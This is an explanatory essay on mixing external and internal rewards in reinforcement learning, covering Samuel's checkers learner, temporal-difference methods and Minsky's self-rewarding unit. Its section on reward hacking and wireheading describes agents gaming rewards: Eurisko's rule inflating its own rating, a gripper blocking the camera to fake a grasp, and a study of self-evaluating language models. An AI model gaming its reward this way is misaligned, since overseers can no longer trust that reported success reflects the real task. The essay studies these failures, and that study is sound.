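# Combining external and internal rewards, and agents that pursue reward they generate themselves

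## External reward, internal reward and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores what it does. The reward usually comes from outside the program, for example from a game's score, a sensor that registers a finished job, or a checker that compares an answer with the correct one. A program can also compute its own rewards, for instance by scoring how far an event differed from its prediction or by rating its own work. Designers add such rewards because they often speed up learning. The risk is that the program's own rewards are easier to collect than the ones for the task, and it collects those instead.

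### Agent, policy, reward and return

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the usual vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. The agent learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and observes a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a robot that collects empty soda cans, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 per can, zero most of the rest of the time, and perhaps a negative reward when it bumps into something.

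The agent's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by way of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 the step after that. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect reward sooner. Sutton and Barto include an exercise about a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discount. The robot never gets better at escaping, because a slow escape earns exactly as much as a quick one. Discounting also keeps endless sums of reward finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

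The return is unknown in advance, so most methods have the agent learn a value function, which predicts the return it will get from a given situation. The agent can learn these predictions by averaging the returns that followed each situation, or by bootstrapping, which means adjusting one prediction towards another.

### Why designers add a reward of their own making

External reward, r_ext, measures how well the agent does the task its designers want done. In its simplest form, it is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls this form extremely sparse because the agent gets no supervision on the way to the goal. If a task takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt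 gets a reward of 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

One remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress towards the task, such as closeness to the goal. Designers must know what progress looks like, and they can be wrong. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them at the cost of losing the game. They prefer to put such prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value function and reward only winning.

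The other remedy is internal reward, r_int, which the agent's own machinery computes. Sutton and Barto, however, treat all reward as external to the agent, because reward defines the task and so must lie beyond what the agent can change arbitrarily. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, reconciles the two by using "agent" to mean only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. The component that produces the reward can then sit in the same body, much as a brain's reward system does, and "internal" means internal to that whole body. The learning component must still be unable to set its reward at will, and calling the reward internal does not guarantee this.

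An internal signal can serve as a bonus, as a training target or as a substitute for outside reward.

An internal reward used as a bonus is added to the external reward and gives the agent feedback between successes. The best-known kind is the novelty bonus, which leads the agent to explore by giving it more reward for situations it has seldom met.

Barto describes methods that train an agent on its own predictions. A component called an adaptive critic learns to predict return, and if an action raises the prediction, the method strengthens the tendency to take that action. The rise in predicted return "acts as a reward itself", so the agent can learn before the task ends. Barto compares this with secondary reinforcement in animals, where a stimulus that has repeatedly come before food becomes rewarding in its own right.

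Internal reward can substitute for external reward when there is none. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Latyshev and Panov (2023), describes agents that explore on internal reward alone to build a model of how their environment works. The agents then use the model to learn tasks that their designers set later.

### The weighted sum

When both rewards are present, the common way to combine them is to add them with a weight:

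r = r_ext + β·r_int

β is an exchange rate. It fixes how much of the task the agent should give up for one unit of its own reward. Some researchers write the sum differently: Yu and colleagues give it as λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing through by 1 − λ turns this into the first form with β = λ/(1 − λ), and since dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, the two are equivalent.

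How to choose the weight β is less clear. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers typically fix it in advance and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning and the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states.

### A goal and a button

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 stands next to a button. If it sets off for the goal now, it arrives on the fifth step, receives an external reward of 1, and the episode ends. The return from setting off is therefore 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Each press of the button takes one step and gives an internal reward of β, and the button never stops working.

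Pressing forever has a value of β/(1 − 0.9), or 10β. That exceeds 0.656, the value of going to the goal, once β exceeds (1 − 0.9) × 0.656, or about 0.066. A bonus one fifteenth the size of the goal reward is therefore enough to keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. The same threshold follows from considering a single press, which delays the goal by one step and lowers its value from 0.656 to 0.590, a loss of 0.066. If β is larger than that loss, the agent should press, and because the press leaves it in the same position, it should keep pressing forever.

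The threshold falls quickly with distance. If the goal is fifty steps away, heading for it is worth about 0.0057, and a bonus of 0.0006 per press is enough to keep the agent at the button. With the goal back at five steps, raising γ to 0.99 also lowers the threshold, from 0.066 to below 0.01, because a more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the endless stream of small bonuses.

In general, according to the blog post *Goal Hijacking*, an agent abandons its goal when the discounted internal reward it could collect forever exceeds the discounted goal reward plus the internal reward it would collect on the way to the goal. The endless stream is worth at most β times the largest possible internal reward, divided by 1 − γ, so designers could in principle make the goal reward large enough to exceed it. The post objects that, in practice, discounting removes most of the value of a distant goal,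 and plentiful internal reward can exceed what is left.

If the button's reward starts at 0.36 and halves with each press, the first three presses give 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09. Each is more than the 0.066 the agent loses by delaying one step, so these presses are worth the delay. The fourth gives only 0.045, so it is not.

| Presses before leaving | Internal reward collected | Worth of the goal | Total |
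|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.531 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.478 | 1.073 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.430 | 1.058 |
| never leaves | 0.655 | 0 | 0.655 |

So the agent presses the button three times and then walks to the goal, completing the task on the eighth step instead of the fifth. If the button's reward had stayed at its initial level, pressing it would have been worth 3.6, and the agent would have kept pressing it forever.

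A designer can also limit the bonus by capping it. *ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models, adds an internal score to the external reward but limits it to a fixed fraction of the size of the external reward for the same answer. Under such a cap, pressing the button would earn no bonus, since it earns no external reward. But the bonus also disappears wherever external reward is missing, which is where a designer most needs it. A cap therefore suits tasks in which the agent already succeeds some of the time.

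### What "decay" can mean

The word has at least three meanings in this field, and they protect the task to very different degrees.

Discounting makes a reward count for less the further away it is. In the example, it works against the task because the goal is distant and the button is close. Designers can also discount the two rewards differently. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts a language model's reward for a correct answer but not a small reward for correct formatting. (It calls the formatting reward "intrinsic" because the agent does not need it to learn the best policy, which is a looser sense of the word than the one above.) Leaving the formatting reward undiscounted is harmless if the model can earn it only once per answer. With an endless button, undiscounted rewards would add up without limit, so the agent would prefer the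 button for any β above zero.

When the weight falls over training, it follows a schedule set by the designers, and the agent's behaviour within an episode does not affect it. Suppose the button gives a steady reward of β, and the designers set β to 0.36 in the first round of training, then 0.18, 0.09 and 0.045. The best policy is to press the button forever in the first three rounds and to go straight to the goal in the fourth. The schedule therefore removes the distortion in the end. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this is desirable: an internal reward that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best one. But an agent that has spent three rounds pressing the button may know very little about the route to the goal when the fourth begins.

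How fast to lower the weight depends on how good the internal signal is. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) tested this on simulated walking and running bodies, with an internal reward that drew on an expert's behaviour. Slow decay worked well for two of the bodies, Walker2d and Ant. Fast decay did better for a third, HalfCheetah, whose expert was poor, because the agent could use the expert's limited help early on and then rely on external reward. The experimenters chose these rates knowing beforehand how strong each expert was. A designer without that knowledge would have to find the rate by trial.

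A bonus that shrinks with repetition depends on what the agent does, as the reward from the worn-out button does. The agent will leave if the bonus eventually drops below what it loses by delaying and stays there. *Goal Hijacking* recommends a novelty bonus that falls with the number of visits to a state, so that the total available is finite, but the total need not be finite. If the button gave a reward of 0.36 divided by the number of the press, the undiscounted sum would grow without limit, and the agent would still leave after five presses, because the next reward would be less than the 0.066 it loses by delaying.

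A reward for surprise should shrink on its own as the agent learns. Latyshev and Panov accept either this or a falling weight on the internal reward as a way to remove the bias it introduces. But a reward for failed predictions does not fade when outcomes are random, because no amount of practice lets an agent predict a fair coin. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to bonuses that do not separate uncertainty due to ignorance, which learning removes, from uncertainty due to chance, which remains.

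### Reward hacking and wireheading

An agent that stays at the button is doing what the summed reward encourages. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In some, the reward itself is flawed, and the designers have to change what they reward. In others, the reward is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge, so the environment needs fixing. *Goal Hijacking* uses the term only for flawed proxies, arguing that a novelty bonus can lure an agent away from its goal while working exactly as intended. The broader usage seems preferable here, since the designers did not intend the agent to be drawn away from its goal either.

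Wireheading, also called *reward tampering* (*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, 2026), is reward hacking in which the agent acts on the reward signal itself or on the observations that feed it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) explains that the distinction matters in practice because ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward. The distinction is not always clear. The paper classes as ordinary reward hacking a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This could just as well be called wireheading, since the gripper was interfering with the observation that determined its reward.

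The word "wirehead" goes back to an experiment on rats. James Olds and Peter Milner were giving a rat brief electric shocks to the brain through an implanted electrode as it moved about an open space. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). He and Milner then let rats deliver the shocks themselves, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). The word itself came later, from science fiction, and refers to the wire.

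*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal that stimulated their brains. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. When it stimulated the brain, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus it was often around 5,000. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated stronger shocks to their feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated to get food.

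Whether the rats ever had enough stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they had the pedal all day. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, and 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

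Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, gives a more extreme account, in which the animal stimulates itself without rest, loses all interest in food, water, sex and sleep, and dies early. Olds's review does not support this for every rat, since one slept and others slowed down. Yampolskiy's general definition of wireheading does not depend on this account, however. He defines it as triggering the reward system directly instead of doing the things in the world that the reward goes with, much as a counterfeiter makes money without making anything that people would pay for.

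Yampolskiy's two early machine examples come from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them. To fix this, Lenat moved the code that computed the reward out of the part of the program that Eurisko could change.

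## Samuel's checkers program and learning from one's own predictions

Lenat had to move Eurisko's reward code out of the program's reach. Two decades earlier, Arthur Samuel of IBM had faced a related problem with a program that learned to play checkers. His 1959 paper reports that after 8 to 10 hours of machine play, the program played better than the person who wrote it. It learned by adjusting its score for one position towards its score for a later one. Both scores came from the same formula, so the program was improving the formula using the formula's own output.

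### How the program scored a position

To choose a move, the program generated every legal move, every reply, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three plies (a ply is one move by one side). It searched deeper where a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20 plies. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards. A position took the highest score among its successors if the machine was to move and the lowest if the opponent was, on the assumption that the opponent would pick the worst move for the machine. The score this gave the current position was its "backed-up score", and the program played the move that led to it.

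The scores themselves came from what Samuel calls a scoring polynomial, which is a weighted sum:

score = k·(piece advantage) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x is the difference between the two sides' ratings on some feature of the board. Some of the features resemble ideas that checkers experts use. Samuel found others more or less by accident, such as a measure of how far the pieces spread out from one diagonal. The coefficients c determine how much each feature counts. Learning could change the size and sign of every c and swap features in and out from a list of 38.

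The polynomial has no term for winning. A player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move, which happens at most once a game, so the program tested for it separately. A search that always reached the end of the game would not need the polynomial. Since the search almost never got that far, the program used piece advantage as a proxy for winning, and the other features as proxies for piece advantage when the search found no capture.

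### Correcting one score towards a later one

Samuel first studied a simple method he calls rote learning. The program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores. When a later three-ply search ended on a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already came from a three-ply search, so it effectively searched six plies ahead. It then stored the new score for use in later games, a simple form of bootstrapping. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program was a better-than-average novice. It opened well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had not improved much.

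His second method changed the polynomial. It used two players, Alpha, which adjusted its coefficients after every move, and Beta, which kept the same polynomial for a whole game. At each turn, Alpha subtracted the score it had given the board at its previous turn from the backed-up score of the current board to get a difference called delta. For example, if Alpha scored a position at 4 and the search returned 7 after each side had moved once, delta was +3. The first score was probably too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight. If delta was negative, those features should have had less weight.

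To turn this into new coefficients, the program kept a running correlation C for each feature, which recorded how often the sign of the feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta:

C ← C + (±1 − C)/N

The program used +1 when the signs agreed and −1 when they did not. N started at 16 and never rose above 256, so recent moves always kept some influence. The feature with the highest correlation received the largest coefficient, and the program scaled the others down by powers of two. A feature with a third of the highest correlation received an eighth of the largest coefficient. Small changes in the correlations could therefore cause large changes in play.

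### The "logical difficulty"

The trouble with this method, Samuel writes, is that "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial". He still had reason to expect it to work, because the backed-up score, unlike the first score, includes the consequences of several moves played under the real rules of the game. If the search finds that a move loses a piece, the piece count falls, however bad the other coefficients are. The further ahead the search goes, the less the quality of the polynomial matters.

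This reasoning shows that the corrections can carry information about checkers, but not that they must. In a footnote, Samuel admits a "logical fallacy" in his argument, because the program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then have the same score, delta would always be zero, and the program would stop learning with a polynomial that could not tell a good move from a bad one. Any constant score has this problem, because the method favors agreement between successive scores and the program receives no explicit reward to tie them to anything else.

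Samuel's remedy was the piece-advantage term, which the program calculated separately and gave a fixed weight that learning could not alter. His claim that this term prevents a constant score is slightly too strong, because the total would be constant again if the adjustable features added up to the exact negative of the piece advantage. That would take an unlikely combination of coefficients, but a partial cancellation is easier to reach and would already weaken the term.

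The piece-advantage term also set the program's goal. Samuel notes that if a designer reversed its sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and with learning it would only play "a better and better give-away game". Piece advantage was the closest thing the program had to an external reward, although it was a proxy for winning, with the same weakness as rewarding a chess program for captures. Samuel also doubled a move's effect on the correlations when the piece count changed, and quadrupled it when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss.

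Samuel added a "sense of direction" to the rote-learning version. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move led to a winning score. Its scores did not distinguish a move that finished the game from one that wasted time. Samuel therefore reduced the magnitude of a score slightly each time it moved back by one ply. If a win counts 100 and each ply costs 1, a win three plies away scores 97 and a win seven plies away scores 93, so the program takes the shorter route. A loss three plies away scores −97 and a loss seven plies away scores −93, so a losing program delays the loss. This reduction works like a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the two wins would be worth 0.970 and 0.932 of their full value. Samuel writes that several early attempts at learning failed because they did not take direction properly into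 account.

The third safeguard used the results of games. When Alpha beat Beta, or was ahead when a game was cut short, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. When Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero, a deliberately drastic change. Samuel saw this as a way to escape from local peaks, where every small change makes play worse although a much better polynomial exists elsewhere. It would work just as well on a polynomial whose predictions agreed with one another but no longer tracked winning, and Samuel's records do not show which of the two problems it fixed.

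### What happened in the games

In the first series of 28 games, the polynomial was unstable. At least 20 different features held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them lost the top place and later regained it with the opposite sign. Samuel reports the games in groups of seven:

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
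| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching better than average |

Alpha lost most of its games in the last group, when it was playing its best, because Beta had by then inherited good polynomials from Alpha and was harder to beat. A program's results against a copy of itself are a poor measure of its absolute strength, so Samuel also relied on human opponents.

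Some of the instability arose because Alpha's coefficients changed between the first score and the second, so part of delta came from the change in the formula and not from the game. Samuel neglected this in early experiments and saw oscillations, which he compares to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He fixed the problem by recalculating the saved score with the new coefficients after each correction. Moving targets of this kind remain a problem in modern systems.

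Bad play by the opponent could also mislead the program. If the opponent blundered, the later score was high, and Alpha credited its own earlier position. In a second series, Samuel therefore had the program correct only the features that had pointed the wrong way after a positive delta, but all of them after a negative delta. He also slowed the introduction of new features and required a majority of wins before Beta copied Alpha. Alpha then won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The two series are not strictly comparable, since Beta copied Alpha less often in the second, partly by design and partly because of a programming error. Samuel concluded that the process looked much more stable, but that he had played too few games to prove it.

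### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, calls the checkers program the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. These methods learn from the difference between one prediction and the next, whereas most prediction methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome. If a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%, a temporal-difference method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rained.

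This method can still learn from the outcome, because the changes between forecasts add up to the full error. Suppose the forecasts from Monday to Friday are 0.5, 0.75, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it rains on Saturday, which counts as 1. The successive changes are +0.25, −0.15, +0.10, +0.20 and +0.10, which add up to 0.5, the amount by which Monday's forecast fell short. Sutton uses this identity to prove that one form of the method, in which forecasts are weighted sums, makes the same total correction as waiting for the outcome. It needs far less memory because it does not have to store the whole week. The identity requires the last term in the series to be a real outcome. Samuel's program had no such term, apart from the information about wins and pieces that its search found.

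Other forms in the same family give more of the correction to recent predictions, and the simplest corrects only the latest one. With rewards included, this simplest form is

V(now) ← V(now) + α·[r + γ·V(next) − V(now)]

V is the value function, r is the external reward received on the step, and α is the step size, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. The target is r + γ·V(next), the reward plus the agent's own prediction for the next situation, discounted by γ. On a typical step, that prediction makes up most or all of the target.

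Suppose the agent starts five steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Its predictions all start at 0, and α is 1, so each update goes all the way to the target. On the first walk to the goal, only the prediction for the last situation changes, from 0 to 1. On the second walk, the prediction for the situation before it becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third and fourth walks give 0.81 and 0.729 to the next two situations back, and on the fifth the starting point reaches its correct value, 0.656. On each walk, only the last update uses the reward, while every other update copies a discounted prediction one step back.

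### Predictions as reinforcement

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used predictions to train a controller to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only outside signal was a failure signal, which arrived when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. The push that caused the failure might have come many steps earlier, so the system paired a component that chose the pushes with an adaptive critic, which learned from the failure signal to evaluate the situation at each step.

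Researchers came to call the critic's output internal reinforcement. Lin and Lin, in *Reinforcement Learning for An ART-Based Fuzzy Adaptive Learning Control Network*, describe a critic that predicts the external signal and supplies the acting part with "a more informative internal reinforcement signal". In the usual version this signal is the error term from the update above:

r_int = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

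Suppose failure gives −1, γ is 0.95, and the critic predicts −0.1 for a steady pole and −0.6 for one that leans badly. A push that takes the pole from steady to leaning produces an internal reinforcement of 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.1 = −0.47, even though the external reward is still 0. A push that returns the pole to steady produces 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.6 = +0.505.

This kind of internal reward is hard to exploit. An agent that repeatedly lets the pole lean and then recovers it collects −0.47 and +0.505 in turn, a net 0.035 per cycle. The loss cancels nearly all of the gain, and the small remainder reflects a real benefit, since each cycle postpones failure. Some shaping rewards are harmless for much the same reason. Pressing the novelty button in the earlier example caused no such loss to offset the gain.

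But the protection depends on accurate predictions. If the critic wrongly predicts high reward from some situation, the controller will steer towards it. The agent corrects the error if it gets there, receives no reward, and lowers the prediction. Marvin Minsky's unit U, an early proposal for a machine that reinforces itself on its own predictions, raises the same question of what happens when external reward stops.

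### What the discount does when no reward arrives

If r is 0 everywhere and the agent wanders forever, the correct value of every situation is 0. The predictions are self-consistent if each one equals γ times the next.

With γ = 1, any constant prediction satisfies this. If every prediction is 10, each target is 0 + 1 × 10, so the error is always 0 and the agent keeps expecting a return of 10 that never comes. The checkers polynomial that counts squares fails in the same way.

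With γ below 1, a constant prediction c must satisfy c = γc, so c must be 0. If predictions vary between situations, the largest in absolute value is at most γ times the size of some prediction no larger than it, so it must also be 0. If the agent learns each prediction separately, its updates move them all toward 0. In a situation that leads back to itself, each update multiplies V by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.99, and a false prediction halves in about 69 updates. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.999, and halving takes about 690 updates.

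Ending the task in a state of known value can have the same effect. In a game that always finishes, nothing follows the final position, so its prediction is fixed, and the earlier predictions have to agree with it even if γ is 1. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, played against itself and corrected each prediction of winning towards the next one, much as Alpha did, with γ = 1 and a reward only for winning. After 300,000 games the first version matched the best earlier backgammon programs, which relied on extensive expert knowledge, and later versions came close to the best human players. Tesauro also used a neural network and far more games than Samuel, so comparing the two programs does not isolate the effect of the reward. TD-Gammon does show that learning predictions from later predictions can work extremely well when the last one is corrected towards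 the real result.

### When discounting is not enough

The argument for γ below 1 relied on the agent being able to change each prediction independently. Samuel's program could not do this, because it used the same coefficients to evaluate every position. Neural networks also share weights across inputs.

The smallest example of the problem has two states and a single weight w. The agent values the first state at w and the second at 2w. Moving from the first to the second brings no reward, and the correct value of both is 0, which w = 0 would give exactly. Suppose the agent updates only on the move from the first state to the second. The error is γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w, so each update gives

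w ← w·[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

The bracket is greater than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it is 1.098:

| Updates | Value of first state (w) | Value of second state (2w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10.98 | 21.96 |
| 2 | 12.06 | 24.11 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 51 |
| 25 | 104 | 207 |
| 50 | 1,070 | 2,140 |

The agent raises its value estimate for the first state because its estimate for the second is higher. The two estimates share a weight, so this raises the second by twice as much, and the first state then looks even more undervalued. A smaller α slows this growth but cannot stop it.

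The example never updates on the second state, so nothing corrects the false prediction made there. Suppose this state leads to the end of the task, again with no reward, and the agent updates on that step too. The error there is −2w, and because the value changes twice as fast as the weight, the update multiplies w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. A full round now multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, about 0.66, and after ten rounds w has fallen from 10 to 0.15.

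An agent that learns only from its current behaviour makes both updates in the proportion in which the steps occur. Its predictions can diverge when it learns from other experience, such as old records or another policy's actions, that includes the first step but leaves out the second. Divergence requires shared weights, bootstrapping and this mismatch in experience, a combination that researchers call the deadly triad. It can happen even when the weights can represent the correct values exactly. In Baird's counterexample, they can do so with seven states sharing eight weights and a reward that is always 0, but the predictions still diverge at any step size, even when the learner has a complete model of the environment.

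### The best of ten guesses

A separate error pushes predictions upwards in agents that pick the action with the highest prediction. Q-learning, one of the most common methods, learns a value Q for each action in each state and uses the target

r + γ·max Q(next, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions a available next. Imagine ten actions, all worth exactly 0, with independent estimates that are off by random noise of standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. But the highest of the ten is usually one whose noise was large and positive, and on average it comes to about 1.54. The agent therefore trains the previous state towards 1.54γ when the truth is 0.

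The error then passes back to the predictions for earlier states. If every state had ten such actions and the noise never faded, the bias at each step would add to the bias from the step after it, up to a total of 1.54γ/(1 − γ). That is about 14 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99. Real noise shrinks as the agent gathers experience, so this is a pessimistic case, but it shows how small errors can accumulate when the discount is close to 1.

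The bias also changes what agents do. In a textbook test, the agent can go right, which ends the task with a reward of 0, or left, to a state with many actions whose rewards are very noisy and average −0.1. Going left is therefore always a mistake. Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, because at least one of the many noisy actions always looks good. The agent is then pursuing a reward that exists only in its own estimates. It improves with experience but continues to choose left too often.

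Samuel's search took a maximum too, but it took a minimum at each of the opponent's turns. Errors in the estimates tend to make a maximum too high and a minimum too low, so the two partly offset each other. This gave his program some protection that an agent playing alone lacks.

The standard remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. One set is used to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. The second set doesn't share the lucky errors that made an action look best in the first, so in the example with ten worthless actions the average estimate falls from 1.54 to 0. In the left-or-right test, the bias has almost no effect on a double Q-learner.

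### How current systems keep predictions in check

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the value function, often combines all three parts of the triad. The network shares its weights across states, its training targets include its own predictions, and many algorithms train on stored experience because new experience takes a lot of time or computation to collect. In practice these systems usually stay stable because they use several techniques that each address part of the problem.

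The best known is the target network, a second, frozen copy of the agent's network. The agent calculates targets from the copy and refreshes it only occasionally. Samuel's oscillations came from a target that moved with every correction, and freezing the copy stops that movement between refreshes, but it does not remove the divergence. In the two-state example, with a refresh every 50 updates, w rises to just under 20 in the first 50 updates instead of 1,070. After the refresh, the copy holds the higher value, and w nearly doubles again with each new copy, passing 1,000 after about 310 updates. A target network gives other experience more time to correct the predictions, but they still diverge if the agent never gets that experience.

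Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, counter the growth directly. In the two-state example, the second state has double the value only because its input is 2 and the first state's is 1. Rescaling makes both inputs 1, so both states have the value w, and each update multiplies w by 1 − α(1 − γ), which shrinks it. The agent in this small example can then no longer tell the two states apart, but a large network has many signals and keeps most of the distinction. Some recent algorithms use normalisation without a target network.

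Designers who know the largest possible return can also cap the target at that value. If a task gives a reward of 1 at most once, no prediction should exceed 1. In the example, a cap of 1 would bring w down from 10 to 1 and keep it there. The prediction would still be wrong, but it could not grow without limit.

To counter the bias from the maximum, many algorithms for robot control train two value networks and use the lower prediction in the target. The resulting estimates tend to be slightly too low, which is usually safer than too high. An agent seeks out actions it overrates and copies their inflated values into earlier states, but it tends to avoid actions it underrates, so those errors spread less. However, it may never discover that an action it avoids is good.

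Other methods rely less on their own predictions. Some learn only from fresh experience with the current policy, which removes the mismatch that the two-state example depends on. Others add up several steps of real reward before using a prediction in the target. Some methods for training language models use no value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores each one, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. As long as the scores come from outside the model, its own predictions cannot inflate them.

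## Minsky's self-rewarding machine and a test of the idea

A machine that learns from external rewards can learn only while someone provides them. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky proposed a machine that would learn to produce the rewards itself and could then continue learning alone. He started with a simpler setup, in which a Trainer watches the machine and sends it a positive or negative signal after each response. The Trainer must be able to recognise success but does not need to know how to solve the problem.

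If the Trainer can recognise only a complete solution, reward is sparse and most small changes to the machine's behaviour make no difference to the result, so the machine has little to guide it. Minsky proposed that the machine learn what the Trainer rewards and then give itself partial rewards along the way.

### A rule that averages past rewards

His example of learning from a Trainer is an animal that turns left or right on each trial. It turns right with probability p, and the Trainer wants it to turn right. A reward changes p by the rule

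p ← θp + (1 − θ)

and a negative signal changes it by

p ← θp

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward moves p a fraction 1 − θ of the way towards 1, and a negative signal moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. With θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, two rewards in a row raise p to 0.55 and then 0.595, and a negative signal after that lowers it to about 0.536.

The two rules become one if c = 2p − 1 replaces p, so that c runs from −1 to 1, and Z stands for the Trainer's signal, +1 or −1:

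c ← θc + (1 − θ)Z

Each c contains the previous c, which contains the one before. Starting from c = 0 and writing out the whole chain gives

c = (1 − θ)·(Z₁ + θZ₂ + θ²Z₃ + …)

where Z₁ is the latest signal, Z₂ the one before it, and so on. So c is a weighted average of all past signals, and the weights shrink by a factor of θ for each step back in time. For θ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066, and the seven latest signals together carry just over half the total weight. Decay in this section means this kind of fading with age, not discounting.

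A small θ makes the machine adapt quickly but also makes it sensitive to chance. With θ = 0.5, the last two signals carry three quarters of the weight. A θ near 1 smooths out the noise but slows learning. Samuel's running correlation is the same rule with θ = 1 − 1/N, so his θ rose from about 0.94 to 0.996 as N grew. Minsky called this compromise ingenious, but he doubted that averaging schemes should play a central role in intelligent machines, because a more intelligent learner should more often be able to draw a definite conclusion from a single experience.

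### A unit that reproduces the reward

Minsky then adds a unit, which he labels U, between the Trainer and the machine. U receives the Trainer's signals and the machine's sensations of its environment. It learns which sensations have often come just before a reward, and when one of them occurs again, U itself sends the machine the reward signal. U learns by association, as Pavlov's dogs did, rather than by reward. If the early problems are well chosen, the sensations that U has learned to reward are signs of real progress, and the machine should eventually be able "to detach itself from the Trainer".

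Suppose a machine has to find a key, open a door with it and enter a lit room, and the Trainer rewards only the last step. U can learn to reward an open door, because the Trainer's signal often follows it. U cannot yet learn to reward finding the key, because the next step is usually opening the door, which the Trainer does not reward.

Minsky adds an optional connection, Z_U, which feeds U's own rewards back into U as if they had come from the Trainer. U can then use its reward for the open door to learn to reward finding the key, and the machine can work through a long chain of subproblems. Minsky calls the scheme "quite powerful, in principle".

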